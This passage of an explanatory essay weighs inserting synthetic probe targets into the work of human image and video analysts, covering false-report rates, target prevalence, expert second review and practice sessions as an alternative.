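Even a reliable check might fail occasionally. If 100 analysts each work 200 shifts a year and report nine probes a shift, the check has to stop about 180,000 false reports a year. If it failed once in 100,000 reports, about two a year would get through. At an airport, that would mean two unnecessary bag searches. In a military operation, the harm could be much greater, so probes should not be used in work where a report can lead to a strike within minutes or where troops depend on the analyst for warning.

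### Is it worth doing?

The case for probes is strongest where real targets are very rare. If one clip in 10,000 contains a target, an analyst who reviews 400 clips a shift sees one about every 25 shifts. That is too few to judge the analyst's performance, and a laboratory test with common targets might overstate it. If probes made up 2.9% of clips, the share of clips with a target would rise from 0.01% to about 3%, which might also make the analyst more willing to report one.

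But the same analyst would see about 290 probes for every real target. Like a screener at a checkpoint, they might start to treat every target as a test, marking it promptly but taking the next step less seriously. Commanders who know about the system may also wonder whether a surprising report is real. Reliable safeguards would reduce this doubt only if people understood and trusted them.

Experts could also measure an analyst's misses without synthetic targets, by reviewing a sample of the analyst's clips and recording how many of the targets they find were also found by the analyst. This would overstate the analyst's hit rate if both tend to miss the same targets. Researchers made a similar comparison between experienced marine mammal observers and the lookouts the US Navy posts to spot whales and dolphins near its ships. Animals were generally more likely to get within set distances unseen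 by the lookouts than unseen by the observers, according to U.S. Navy Marine Species Monitoring.

The amount of work in a second review depends on prevalence. To collect 125 targets at a prevalence of one in 10,000, the experts would have to watch 1.25 million clips, or 25,000 hours of review at 72 seconds per clip. After the strict filter, where 41% of images contain a target, they would need to review only about 305 images. Probes would also do little to change expectations there, since they would raise prevalence only from 41% to 44%. An organisation with a strict filter can therefore manage without probes for its analysts, but it still has to find out what the filter discards.

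If the aim is to help analysts find more targets, a short burst of practice with recorded targets may be a better first step than live probes. The two worked about equally well for students searching for letters. Practice can run on a separate system, so no fictional target enters real work, and analysts know from the start that it is practice. But it can't measure what analysts miss during an ordinary shift. Live probes could, and the least risky place to try them would be a queue of still images with no urgent deadline, where analysts have time to look again and supervisors have time to catch a mistake.
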